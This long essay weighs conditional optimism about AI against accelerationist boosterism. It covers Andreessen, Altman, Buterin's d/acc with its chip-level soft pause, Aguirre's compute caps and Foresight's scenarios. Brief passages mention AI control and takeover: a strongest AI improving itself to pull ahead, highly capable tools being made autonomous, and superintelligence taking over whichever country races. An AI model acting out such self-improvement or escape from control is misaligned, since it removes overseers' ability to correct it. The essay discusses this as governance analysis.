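"Given" here has to mean "if people do it". People who take vitamins may live longer partly because they are more careful. Similarly, countries that license AI might do well because their governments are generally competent, even if the licensing contributes nothing.

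Here are some invented numbers:

| | P(G given A) | P(G given not-A) | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional optimist | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Booster | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Conditional and unconditional optimists agree on how likely a good future is with proper licensing and disagree only about what happens without it.

Suppose the good future is worth 100 and the alternative is worth nothing. Steering adds 50 to the conditional optimist's expected value and 2 to the booster's. If a safety program has drawbacks worth 10 on the same scale, the conditional optimist should support it and the booster should oppose it.

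Delay sharpens the disagreement. Suppose testing is free but delays the benefits of AI, which lowers the value of the good future from 100 to 95. The conditional optimist expects 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 with testing and 0.4 × 100 = 40 without it, and so wants the testing. The booster expects 85.5 with testing and 88 without it, and so rejects the testing. They can agree on the price of testing and the length of the delay and still disagree about whether to test.

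The 0.9 is the conditional optimist's probability of a good future if someone steers, not an overall forecast. If both people think there is only a 20% chance that anyone will steer, the conditional optimist's overall probability of a good future is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, while the booster's is about 0.88. Conditional optimists can therefore be quite gloomy about what will actually happen.

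A person's optimism also doesn't determine how much reason they have to spend on safety. A fatalist who puts the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.08 has the same gap as the booster, and so has equally little reason to fund steering. Unconditional accelerationists hold roughly this position, since they expect collective steering to fail and promise nothing about the result.

If the bad outcome is human extinction, even a gap of 0.02 in probability amounts to an expected loss of about 160 million of the eight billion people now alive. A booster who took that possibility seriously would still want to spend a great deal on safety. To justify spending little, the booster would also have to believe, for example, that the worst plausible outcome is fairly mild or that steering itself does harm.

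Conditional optimists can still be overestimating when they put the probability with steering at 0.9. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that anything we can imagine technology doing must be nearly within reach. If the true probability with steering is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the gain from steering falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

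### Conditions that name nothing

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of progress, would rather drop the word "optimist". In an article he quotes in The Roots of Progress' *Why I'm a proud solutionist (in MIT Tech Review)*, he complains that optimists can be too quick to play down technology's problems and pessimists too reluctant to believe in solutions. He suggests that people be "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". He later devoted a chapter to solutionism in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he serialised in his newsletter.

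Crawford's idea separates what people should do from what they should expect. A doctor doesn't treat a patient less carefully because the odds are poor, and a solutionist likewise doesn't need to settle on a value for P(G), which nobody knows much about, before starting work. But the attitude doesn't tell anyone which solution to try. A solutionist worried about dangerous AI might ask for a new law, or might ask for more AI. The name can also confuse readers, because Crawford uses it approvingly, while the critic Evgeny Morozov uses "solutionism" for the habit of treating a complicated social problem as if it had a single fix, often a technological one. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of writing by AI executives, counts solutionism in Morozov's sense as one of four parts of an excessive trust in technology.

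Crawford's condition for AI is also vague, at least in its shortest form. The line that introduces his chapter on the subject, on the website Freethink, begins "If we get AI right, it will accelerate empowerment". The Foresight Institute's "if we steer it wisely" has the same weakness. If getting AI right means getting a good result from it, then A is the same as G, and the probability of G given G is 1. Both an extreme pessimist and a booster could agree with that.

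These are blurbs, so they can't be expected to contain a policy program. The episodes described on the Foresight Institute's podcast page are more specific. Anastasia Gamick, who co-founded a research incubator, discusses prioritizing defensive technology, such as biosafety tools, over advancing every technology as fast as possible. The writer Elle Griffin discusses giving authority over AI to the employees who write the code. Someone could take or refuse either action, and a critic could argue that it wouldn't work.

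### When the right action is not to build

In Romer's account, inventors keep inventing after the tax arrives, but in a better direction. Michael Nielsen, a scientist, doubts that a change of direction will always be enough. He had such doubts about AI that he considered taking his book about neural networks offline. Instead of plain optimism, Nielsen (2024) asks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* how a civilisation can enjoy science and technology while supplying enough safety to survive them.

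Nielsen's main worry is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a set of simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks this is weak reassurance and uses the atomic bomb to explain why. Two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city when brought together in just the right way. This would sound absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said the bomb would never go off.

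Nielsen argues that a good future requires more than solving the alignment problem, which many hopeful visions assume developers have done. In his view, obedient AI removes only part of the danger, because even a perfectly obedient system hands enormous power to whoever gives the orders, and that person might lead a doomsday cult.

The order in which people develop technologies also matters. A missile, for example, is less dangerous if its target already has a working shield. But Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that defeat any defence. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. A more plausible danger, he thinks, is tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the branch of science that leads to it, in which case the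 steering action A is to leave something unbuilt.

He also treats safety as a recurring problem, which one good law in 2027 would not be enough to solve. Even small risks compound over time. If a civilisation has a 98% chance of surviving each decade, it has about an 82% chance of surviving a century and about a 13% chance of surviving a thousand years.

The argument's weak point is its evidence that recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen says he won't argue for this in detail, and he suspects that people's views depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of what may still be discovered in matter. He has a reason for not offering more, which is that any route to disaster a person can already describe didn't take a superhuman intelligence to find. That is fair, but it gives a sceptical economist little to assess, and somebody else's intuition is a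 weak reason to suppress a branch of science. Still, someone who doesn't share the intuition can accept a weaker conclusion, that if a dominant recipe is even possible, an optimist is mistaken to decide in advance that nothing should ever be left unbuilt.

### Andreessen's condition

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* looks like unconditional boosterism. Marc Andreessen writes that there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology", including problems that technology caused. He names the precautionary principle as an enemy. Under this principle, people should hold back a technology while they are unsure that it is safe. Of the 14 texts that Pérez-Urbina analysed, only Andreessen's acknowledged no concerns about technology.

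But Andreessen wrote a manifesto because he thinks the good future is at risk. He writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he lists the ideas and institutions that might slow it. His optimism therefore depends on nobody slowing technology down. If A stands for that condition, he could accept the conditional optimist's probabilities exactly, with 0.9 given A and 0.4 given not-A.

The existential-hope camp and the accelerationists are therefore both conditional optimists, but they set different conditions. When A again stands for licensing and testing, Andreessen's numbers reverse. He might say 0.4 with A and 0.9 without it, which gives steering a value of minus 50 on the earlier scale. He isn't strictly a booster either, because he thinks steering matters a great deal and would oppose even a minor regulation, while a booster thinks steering hardly matters and would be indifferent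 to it.

In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a friendly reply to the manifesto, the economics writer Noah Smith distinguishes optimism that much useful technology remains to be discovered from optimism that new technology will make life better. Either kind can be passive, meaning that the good outcome will happen whatever people do, or active, meaning that it will happen only if they take the right steps. Smith mentions someone who thinks that progress will continue only under the right policies but that its results will automatically be good. Andreessen's position is close to this, since he is active about the pace of technology and passive about its benefits. Advocates of existential hope claim to be active about the benefits.

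Smith is an active optimist about both, yet he endorsed the manifesto as a welcome change after a gloomy decade. He objects to several entries on Andreessen's list of enemies, including statism, bureaucracy and monopolies. He points out that government money helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, and that the transistor came from a monopoly's laboratory. If Smith is right, meeting even Andreessen's own condition requires a good deal of government involvement.

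Smith is closer to Andreessen than to Nielsen on whether people should refuse to build a technology. He argues that scientists who decline to develop one, such as AI, are substituting their own judgment for society's, and that innovation "requires faith in society". This is a reasonable complaint about a lone engineer, but it doesn't apply to a legislature that bans a weapon, because then society is the one refusing. Smith also argues for technology on the grounds that it gives people more collective choice, and they could choose to do without something.

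### Altman's path through superintelligence

Sam Altman's position is harder to classify. In an old tweet that appears in Mercatus Center's *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*, he called techno-optimism "the only good solution to our current problems" and attached no condition.

His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is more careful. Altman writes that the takeoff towards superintelligence has already started and that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s. He suggests first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. These are real conditions, since developers could fail at the first and governments or companies could prevent the second.

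Still, "solve alignment" is a goal rather than an action. Altman puts alignment first, which seems to imply that the rest should wait for it, but he doesn't say what a company should do if it has a system ready to release before the problem is solved. He also writes much less about what happens if the first step fails than about what happens if both succeed. A sympathetic reader could give him the conditional optimist's 0.9 and 0.4. Another reader, noticing how smoothly the essay moves towards the 2030s, could give him the booster's 0.9 and 0.88. The essay doesn't include enough information to decide between these readings.

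### Fourteen texts by AI executives

Pérez-Urbina tried to measure this across the industry. He began his study with 19 people who have power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the managing partners of four venture capital firms, along with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He found 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He then took two texts from each of the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject. The resulting 14 include Andreessen's manifesto, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. *The Gentle Singularity* came out after he had collected the sample.

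He coded individual sentences. One code marks the belief that technology will create a better or even utopian world, and another marks the treatment of technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Other codes mark responses to worries about AI, such as dismissing them or proposing a law. To score a text, he counted the codes per thousand words, gave the more forceful ones double weight, and subtracted the critical total from the favourable total. For example, if a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a double-weight favourable code and four with a single-weight one, they add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 to the favourable total.

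The utopian code and the engine-of-progress code appeared together in ten of the 14 texts. This doesn't establish that those ten are boosterism, because a single code covers both "essential" and "inevitable", which are very different claims. Danaher, for example, thinks technology is essential to a good future but denies that the good future is inevitable. The finding also concerns whole texts, so a text could describe a utopia on one page, name a strict condition for it on the next, and still count among the ten.

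Pérez-Urbina also found that writers never just acknowledged a risk. In 13 texts they went on to manage, justify or resolve the worry in a way that favoured technology. He regards this as insidious when the remedy is more technology, because readers gradually stop thinking of any other kind of remedy. But the 13 include the texts he rates as most critical, so the pattern doesn't distinguish boosters from other writers. His scoring also counts a technical remedy as favourable to technology, so a writer who wanted to halt all releases until engineers had found a reliable safety method would get some favourable points for the method.

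Pérez-Urbina's most useful category for judging hopeful visions is "Benign Techno-Optimism". Writers of this kind describe a wonderful future, deny that technology will bring it about unaided, and propose remedies such as laws and institutions. He puts *Machines of Loving Grace* here, along with an article by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The category amounts to conditional optimism. Pérez-Urbina still has reservations about these writers, because he thinks talk of responsible innovation could work as a shield that leaves the industry in charge of its own oversight. He suggests comparing what the companies write with what they lobby for.

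He also found that five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology between their earlier and later texts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved from a balanced article about regulation in 2020 to a strongly favourable one in 2025. Two texts per person can't establish much of a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that the occasion and the audience may explain the differences. Altman's two texts came out in the same year, and one is far more one-sided than the other.

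The study has other limits. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself and reports no check by a second coder. He left out podcasts, interviews and tweets, which excludes Musk altogether. Nearly everyone in the sample works for an American company, and nobody in it writes for a nonprofit like Foresight or FLI. He did not measure effects on readers. He shows that utopian promises and claims about technology as the engine of progress often appear together in executives' writing, but a critic who wants to extend this finding to a story contest would have to code the stories.

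### Questions to put to a hopeful text

A reader can largely tell conditional optimism from boosterism by asking four questions about a single story or essay, without a scoring system.

1. Does the author name the condition? "Wisely", "responsibly" and "if we get it right" don't count, because nobody could check whether people had met them. A tax that starts low and rises on a published schedule does count.

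2. Could the condition fail, and does the author say what would happen then? A writer who gives only P(G given A) has left out the number that distinguishes the two positions. It doesn't have to be an actual number. One honest page about the world in which the regulator never got its budget would do.

3. Who has to act? "Humanity" and "we" have no address. If the answer is a legislature, a company's board or the engineers in a laboratory, readers can ask whether those people have the power to do it and any reason to. Everything may turn out to depend on the companies building the AI, and then the condition amounts to a request to trust them.

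4. May the answer be to delay, or not to build? This is the hardest question for a hopeful vision to pass, because the genre pushes against it. FLI's worldbuilding contest did well on the earlier questions, since entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe. But the rules also stated that AGI had arrived at least five years before 2045, so nobody could enter a world that had looked at the technology and decided to wait until 2060. FLI itself asked for a pause the following year. Andreessen rules out delay as a matter of principle, whereas the contest ruled out a long one as a matter of format, and a reader who sees only the winning stories has no way to tell the difference.

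## How existential-hope advocates separate themselves from accelerationists

The Foresight Institute now runs a contest that gives entrants more freedom than FLI's did. In the AI Futures Challenge 2026, announced on the page for Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, entrants competed for $10,000 by describing a future in which "AI has gone right". The rules don't require that future to include AGI, so an entrant could describe a society that decided to do without it. The course's online gallery includes at least one such world, Promptopia 2035, where AI exists mainly as "Tool AI", meaning capable systems that people control and that have little autonomy.

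Foresight's published criteria don't require any limits on AI either. The judges wanted imagination, ambition with some connection to the present, coherence and hopefulness. The criteria have no equivalent of FLI's question about keeping AGI safe. The $1,000 prize for best institution could go to a well-designed regulator or a well-designed stock exchange. Another gallery entry reforms healthcare with "flawless artificial intelligence", which assumes that the hard problem of making AI reliable has been solved.

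Foresight's general statements are just as open to accelerationist use. Duettmann and Erkers (2023), in *Existential Hope Day 2023*, a report on a day of discussions in San Francisco, wanted a balanced approach that recognises risks and opportunities. In its newsletter, Existential Hope tells readers that great outcomes are possible "if we act intentionally and ambitiously", a condition that Marc Andreessen also meets.

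The people who run the course want it to attract newcomers with the pleasant exercise of inventing a world, then lead them to questions about governance, institutions and alignment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the program who posts as elte conceded that it would probably teach little to readers who already worry about AI. The guest lecturers named in Beatrice Erkers's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope* fit the course's purpose, and an accelerationist would be unlikely to choose them. They include Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI's board, Gary Ackerman, who studies how adversaries might attack, and Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder who wants governments to stop companies from building AGI.

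But inviting Aguirre to lecture doesn't commit Foresight to his conclusions, and a newcomer might enjoy the worldbuilding and ignore the governance material. elte offered no evidence about how often newcomers do this, though the post invited criticism for the next version of the course. An accelerationist wouldn't have to reject any recommendation in the course's stated aims or the contest's criteria.

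### Agreeing with e/acc about growth

Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who posted *Positive visions for AI* on the same forum, begin by agreeing with effective accelerationism's core message that growth, innovation and energy matter enormously and that almost nobody emphasises them enough. In their data on 142 countries, life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with income per person and 0.74 with energy use per person, both on a logarithmic scale. Every country with high average satisfaction is rich and uses a lot of energy.

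Existential-hope advocates disagree with e/acc about what growth is for. The founders of e/acc base their case for growth on physics, while Rudolf and Florence want growth because it makes people's lives better, which gives them a reason to stop wanting it wherever it doesn't. They also accuse accelerationists of treating the strong trend that innovation usually helps people as a law of nature, and so of having no curiosity about exceptions.

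Rudolf and Florence argue that industrialisation was good for ordinary people partly by luck, because a powerful state needed a large, educated and prosperous middle class. AI might not benefit ordinary people in the same way, because if machines do the thinking, a state might become powerful without that middle class. The same worry applies to Rudolf and Florence's own account of progress. For several centuries, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced wealth, and the wealth fed more people. That loop is failing because wealth no longer leads to larger populations. In their replacement, wealth pays for energy to run AI systems, which generate ideas that produce more wealth, and people play no part. Rudolf and Florence see the danger and make their hopes conditional on the new loop staying attached to the human economy.

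Rudolf and Florence's most specific recommendation is to be "very cautious" about using AI systems to improve themselves, since it is unclear whether anyone could control the result. An accelerationist would reject that. But they don't name a law, agency or company that should ensure this caution, and they also want medicine to conquer every cause of death as fast as possible. If a self-improving system seemed likely to speed up medical research, a reader of the essay would have to guess whether they would permit it. They compare AI to a nuclear power station, whose operators keep the reaction from dying out or exploding rather than asking whether uranium is good or bad. The comparison is good, but the operators have control rods, and Rudolf and Florence don't name an equivalent for AI.

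### Choosing what to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is much more specific. He published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto and partly in reply to it. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done people immense good and that even a decade of delay does great harm, but he denies that an inexorable "techno-capital machine" deserves the credit. One generation of technology often causes a problem that the next generation fixes, he writes, but somebody has to make that happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research.

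His proposal, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to do it without handing anyone more central power. Switzerland illustrates the idea. It leaves a great deal to its cantons and to referendums, and Buterin thinks it could survive that way partly because mountains make it hard to invade. He wants inventions that would do for everyone what the mountains did for the Swiss:

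- **Physical defence.** Infrastructure that keeps working when international supply chains fail.
- **Biological defence.** Air filters, early detection of epidemics, and open-source vaccines.
- **Cyber defence.** Safer operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- **Information defence.** Tools such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

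An accelerationist would object to little of this, since technologies such as air filters are uncontroversial. Buterin even tells e/acc readers that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired the essay but counted e/acc, d/acc and effective altruism as "versions of technocratic capitalism", in which technology remains something that happens to most people. He also noticed that Buterin says the pursuit of profit won't select the right technologies but doesn't say how to change markets so that it would.

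Buterin's 2023 essay is tentative about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He distrusts a single global AI project because it could turn into a world government. He also distrusts a balance among many competing AIs, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. He prefers to start with tools that work closely with people, then build brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually merge humans with machines. In nine small polls he ran online, most respondents said they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone than monopolised by one company, government or international body. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing, but he didn't propose one.

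People who work on AI safety answered that his plan may need more time than we have. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the air filters won't be finished in time. His examples of smog and the ozone layer have a related weakness, because people fixed those problems after living with the damage for years. That approach fails if the first serious damage kills everyone.

Buterin accepted the point about time. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), which the news site ChainCatcher carried as *Vitalik's new article* (2025), he admits that the first essay's only strategy for slowing dangerous technology was a vague appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He now supports two measures.

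The first measure is legal liability. Courts could hold users, the companies that offer AI services, and developers responsible for harm. Buterin would add the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay damages when an intruder uses its machines to make a virus has a strong reason to secure them, so the rule would encourage people to build the defences Buterin wants.

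Buterin would turn to his second proposal, a "soft pause", only if liability seemed too weak. It is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that stops the chip unless it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A signature would work for all chips or none, so the three bodies couldn't shut down everyone else while keeping a favoured army's chips running. Buterin says this capability would do developers little harm until somebody used it. An accelerationist would still reject it, because its purpose is to let outsiders stop AI development.

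Coinlive reported one user's reply that the pause is naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement won't happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. That is fair, but it shows only that his plan is about as difficult as the alternatives. His plan also has another problem, because armed forces, which he considers the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe, are the customers best able to demand chips without the component. He doesn't regard either measure as permanent. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later, so the pause is a way to gain time for the defences.

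Another critic argues in *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* that the whole philosophy depends on culture, because people must keep building only the approved kinds of technology and admiring others who do the same long after Buterin is dead, while incentives tend to reshape culture. This is a strong objection to the 2023 essay, which relied heavily on developers' goodwill, but a weaker one to the sequel, which proposes liability as an incentive. In 2025, Buterin's position clearly diverged from accelerationism when he named something he was willing to switch off.

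### Declining to build AGI

Buterin would keep a pause in reserve for an emergency, whereas Aguirre wants limits in place before one arrives. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and that companies should build tools instead.

He breaks AGI down into its initials: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is brilliant but can do nothing else. A small language model is general but weak. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these, though those with two of the properties need more care, and that the gravest danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. His plan has four parts:

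1. Developers report how much computation they use to train and run their largest models.
2. Governments cap it. The initial limits are 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for the computation behind a model's output, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties face strict liability, which means they pay for harm even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and, as Aguirre notes with some amusement, to wild animals. In some cases executives would be criminally liable. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for an exemption.
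4. A regulator licenses powerful systems, and at the top level developers have to demonstrate safety before they build anything.

The caps are more practical than they sound because very few companies make the hardware, so inspectors would have only a few to check. ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines used to make advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips.

Aguirre's vision is still hopeful, since he believes that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. Because millions of human scientists could use better tools, he sees no need for a server farm full of digital geniuses, an idea much like Amodei's. He admits that cures for every disease would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost".

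Aguirre raises some of the best objections himself. One is that the caps will become less effective over time. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, one that needed the full 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would need only about 10²⁵ in 2030 (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), far below the cap. Aguirre replies that regulators could lower the limit or switch to rules about what systems can do, and that the plan gains time even if it doesn't last.

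It may also be hard to keep tools from becoming autonomous. Aguirre concedes that increasing one of the three properties a lot tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to do so. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, but these are research ideas more than finished safeguards.

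Accelerationists would object most to the waiting. Aguirre argues that waiting has an enormous advantage over rushing, because humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. That leaves out the people who die in the meantime. Rudolf and Florence point out that more than 50 million people die each year against their will. On the assumption most generous to accelerationists, that AGI would end death the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would lose about 500 million lives. Among eight billion people, that is equivalent in expected deaths to a 6.25% chance of human extinction (500 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0625). Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 6.25 percentage points.

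In a 2022 survey that Buterin cites, machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5–10% on average. So even on this wild assumption about AGI, a ten-year delay would save about as many lives in expectation as it would lose, provided that the preparation removed most of the risk. If, more realistically, cures take years to develop and reach patients, the delay would lose far fewer lives. The accelerationist's best remaining argument is that the preparation wouldn't work, either because nobody would learn much in ten years or because a rival country would carry on building. Aguirre responds to the second point that the United States and China would each have to conclude that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and then sign an agreement that both can verify. He thinks a race between them would only determine which country superintelligence takes over first.

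In October 2025, FLI put the demand in one sentence of a statement on superintelligence and collected signatures for it. The statement begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. It then calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. Because either condition might never be met, the ban could be permanent, so an accelerationist could not sign the statement.

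The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how anyone would enforce the ban. Aguirre's essay proposes many of the missing mechanisms, but signing the statement didn't mean endorsing his caps. Some signatories may want a much looser ban than he does.

### From proposals to scenarios

Foresight Institute consulted Buterin and Aguirre for the Tool AI and d/acc scenarios in *AI Pathways*, which Erkers wrote with Linda Petrini. When it launched the scenarios in August 2025, the institute said people often mention both futures but rarely work them out in practical detail.

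The scenarios come with timelines, and the forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions about whether particular milestones will happen. Those questions stay open until 2030, so anyone can see if the conditions fail. The detail also lets critics send Foresight specific objections, which a phrase like "steer it wisely" is too vague to allow. One reader of the launch post objected that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient, and that batteries are too expensive for storing several days of power.

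In the Tool AI scenario, people choose to scale up "tools, not agents", where agents are systems that act on their own for long periods. An accelerationist would reject that choice. But Foresight describes this refusal to build AGI without recommending it. In *Two new AI futures mapped out*, Foresight calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Another commenter found this surprising, because only one of the 39 people in his own survey on the forum had voted to ban AI agents. Someone from Foresight replied that most people see Tool AI as an interim solution that preserves the option of building AGI later, when society is better prepared, and that the experts might have answered differently about a world "locked in forever".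 Aguirre also leaves the choice to later generations. Both positions amount to a delay of unknown length, which is still far more than Andreessen would accept.

It is harder to explain why companies would choose tools while their competitors sell agents. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), a podcast episode with Erkers, describes both scenarios as alternatives to a default race towards AGI, meaning one that happens unless somebody intervenes. Companies have kept racing since then. Aguirre's liability rules are one possible intervention. Without something like them, the Tool AI scenario remains a good outcome that very few companies are working towards.

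### A good place to choose from

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, thinks it is too early to choose a final goal for society. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if no one knows yet what that future is. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness might climb to higher ground and look around before deciding where to go.

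MacAskill rejects utopias because later generations have found most of them appalling, and he expects ours to fare no better. He also rejects what Kevin Kelly calls protopia, in which people solve the most urgent problems one by one. That works badly when many enormous problems arrive together, he argues, because somebody has to rank them. The philosopher John Rawls listed goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for equivalents for a whole society, and suggests:

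- material abundance, and scientific and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

Besides abundance, MacAskill wants conditions that help a society change its mind, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. An accelerationist would welcome the abundance but reject the demand to keep options open, because the point of e/acc is to let competition decide where society goes. MacAskill warns against this because he sees little reason to think that markets and rivalry between states will produce anything close to the best result.

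One reader answered that markets might be the viatopia, and proposed preventing any single superintelligence from dominating, taxing harmful side effects, and letting a good future emerge. A second reader objected that economic theory supports only a much weaker claim. Under ideal conditions, a market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that can be true of a world with bliss for one person and misery for eight billion. Making such a society fair might require governments to redistribute wealth on a vast scale. The first reader agreed that redistribution mattered but still thought that markets, taxes and competition law were the place to start.

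So a fairly mild accelerationist could call himself a viatopian if he accepted some taxes. The first reader also asked for a case in which MacAskill's approach and ordinary problem-solving would recommend different actions, and nobody in the exchange offered one. MacAskill himself had raised an obvious candidate, the choice between speeding AI up for the sake of cures and abundance and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He argued that protopianism can't settle this question, but his essay doesn't settle it either. He presents his list as provisional and promises more detail later. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists papers, dated within three weeks of the January 2026 essay, on an international project to develop AGI and on a global convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI progress. Unlike viatopianism, these are arrangements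 that prospective members could refuse to join.

### What "steer it wisely" costs

A critic could accept that Aguirre and Buterin are sincere and still object that the Foresight Institute takes unearned credibility from their proposals. The institute's phrase "if we steer it wisely" sets no condition that anyone could check, and Foresight won't lose a donor or a podcast guest by using it. Andreessen could use the same phrase to mean that wise people should keep regulators from doing the steering.

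A label separates two groups only if members of one would refuse to use it, and even a fairly specific label can fail that test. Buterin complains that some people who call themselves d/acc have dropped the defensive part and describe their own work as "offence". They could adopt the label because it came with no obligations, but they would find it harder to support a concrete measure, such as chips that stop running unless they keep receiving signatures.

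The objection therefore applies to Foresight's tagline, its newsletter and the criteria for its 2026 contest. It also applies to *Positive visions for AI*, even though that essay sharply criticizes e/acc, because an AI company could promise to be "very cautious" and still release its next model on schedule. It applies only partly to MacAskill's essay. An accelerationist would dislike his emphasis on keeping options open, but could put off any practical disagreement until MacAskill said which options he would protect and what he would give up to protect them.

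The charge of emptiness barely applies to Aguirre's plan, though people can call it unworkable or even cruel. Under his caps, chipmakers might sell fewer of their most profitable products, AI companies would give up the goal that many of them were founded to pursue, and patients might wait longer for some cures. FLI's statement and Buterin's soft pause also call for sacrifices, so the charge doesn't fit them either. It applies partly to *AI Pathways*, because the Tool AI scenario involves a sacrifice but Foresight declines to endorse it.

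Foresight can reasonably reply that a tagline has to be short and that a program for newcomers can't open with limits on arithmetic operations. But newcomers are also the least likely to know about Aguirre's caps, so for them the tagline may be most of what Foresight stands for. The institute could partly fix this without adopting anyone's policy by asking every entrant in its next contest to name one thing their world decided not to build and explain who enforced that decision.

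## Shared images of abundance and cosmic expansion

An accelerationist who would not sign FLI's statement on superintelligence might still like the future its signatories hope for, in which people are rich and healthy, machines do most of the work, and some of humanity's descendants might live around other stars. Several critics of the AI industry think this shared vision matters more than any disagreement about bans.

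Accelerationist pictures of the future are closest to those of longtermists, who think that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Nick Bostrom has written about such futures for more than twenty years. In *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated how many lives one could hold (Bostrom, 2003). *Letter from Utopia* is written to present-day humans in the voice of a blissful future being who needs them to bring it into existence (Bostrom, 2008). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers how soon people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive (Bostrom, 2026).

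Opponents have collected some of the most striking lines by other writers. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, quotes Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account. *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, a mocking answer to Marc Andreessen, reproduces his remarks on population. Both critics chose lines that suited their case, so the quotations may be more extravagant than the texts they come from.

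### Four images side by side

The Kardashev scale, one of these images, ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy on its planet, a type 2 all the energy from its star, and a type 3 all the energy in its galaxy.

| | Longtermist writing | e/acc and Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Bostrom says successful AGI would bring "great abundance and efflorescence" | Andreessen wants "abundant intelligence, energy, and material goods" |
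| End of disease and ageing | Bostrom writes, "Train your biggest gun on aging, and fire" | Andreessen says that slowing AI down will cause deaths |
| Energy growth | Bostrom regrets that "unused energy is being flushed down black holes" | Verdon recommends "climbing the Kardashev gradient" |
| Settlement of space | Ord imagines a "vast and glorious" future, and MacAskill sees "a moral case for space settlement" | Verdon hopes to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars" |

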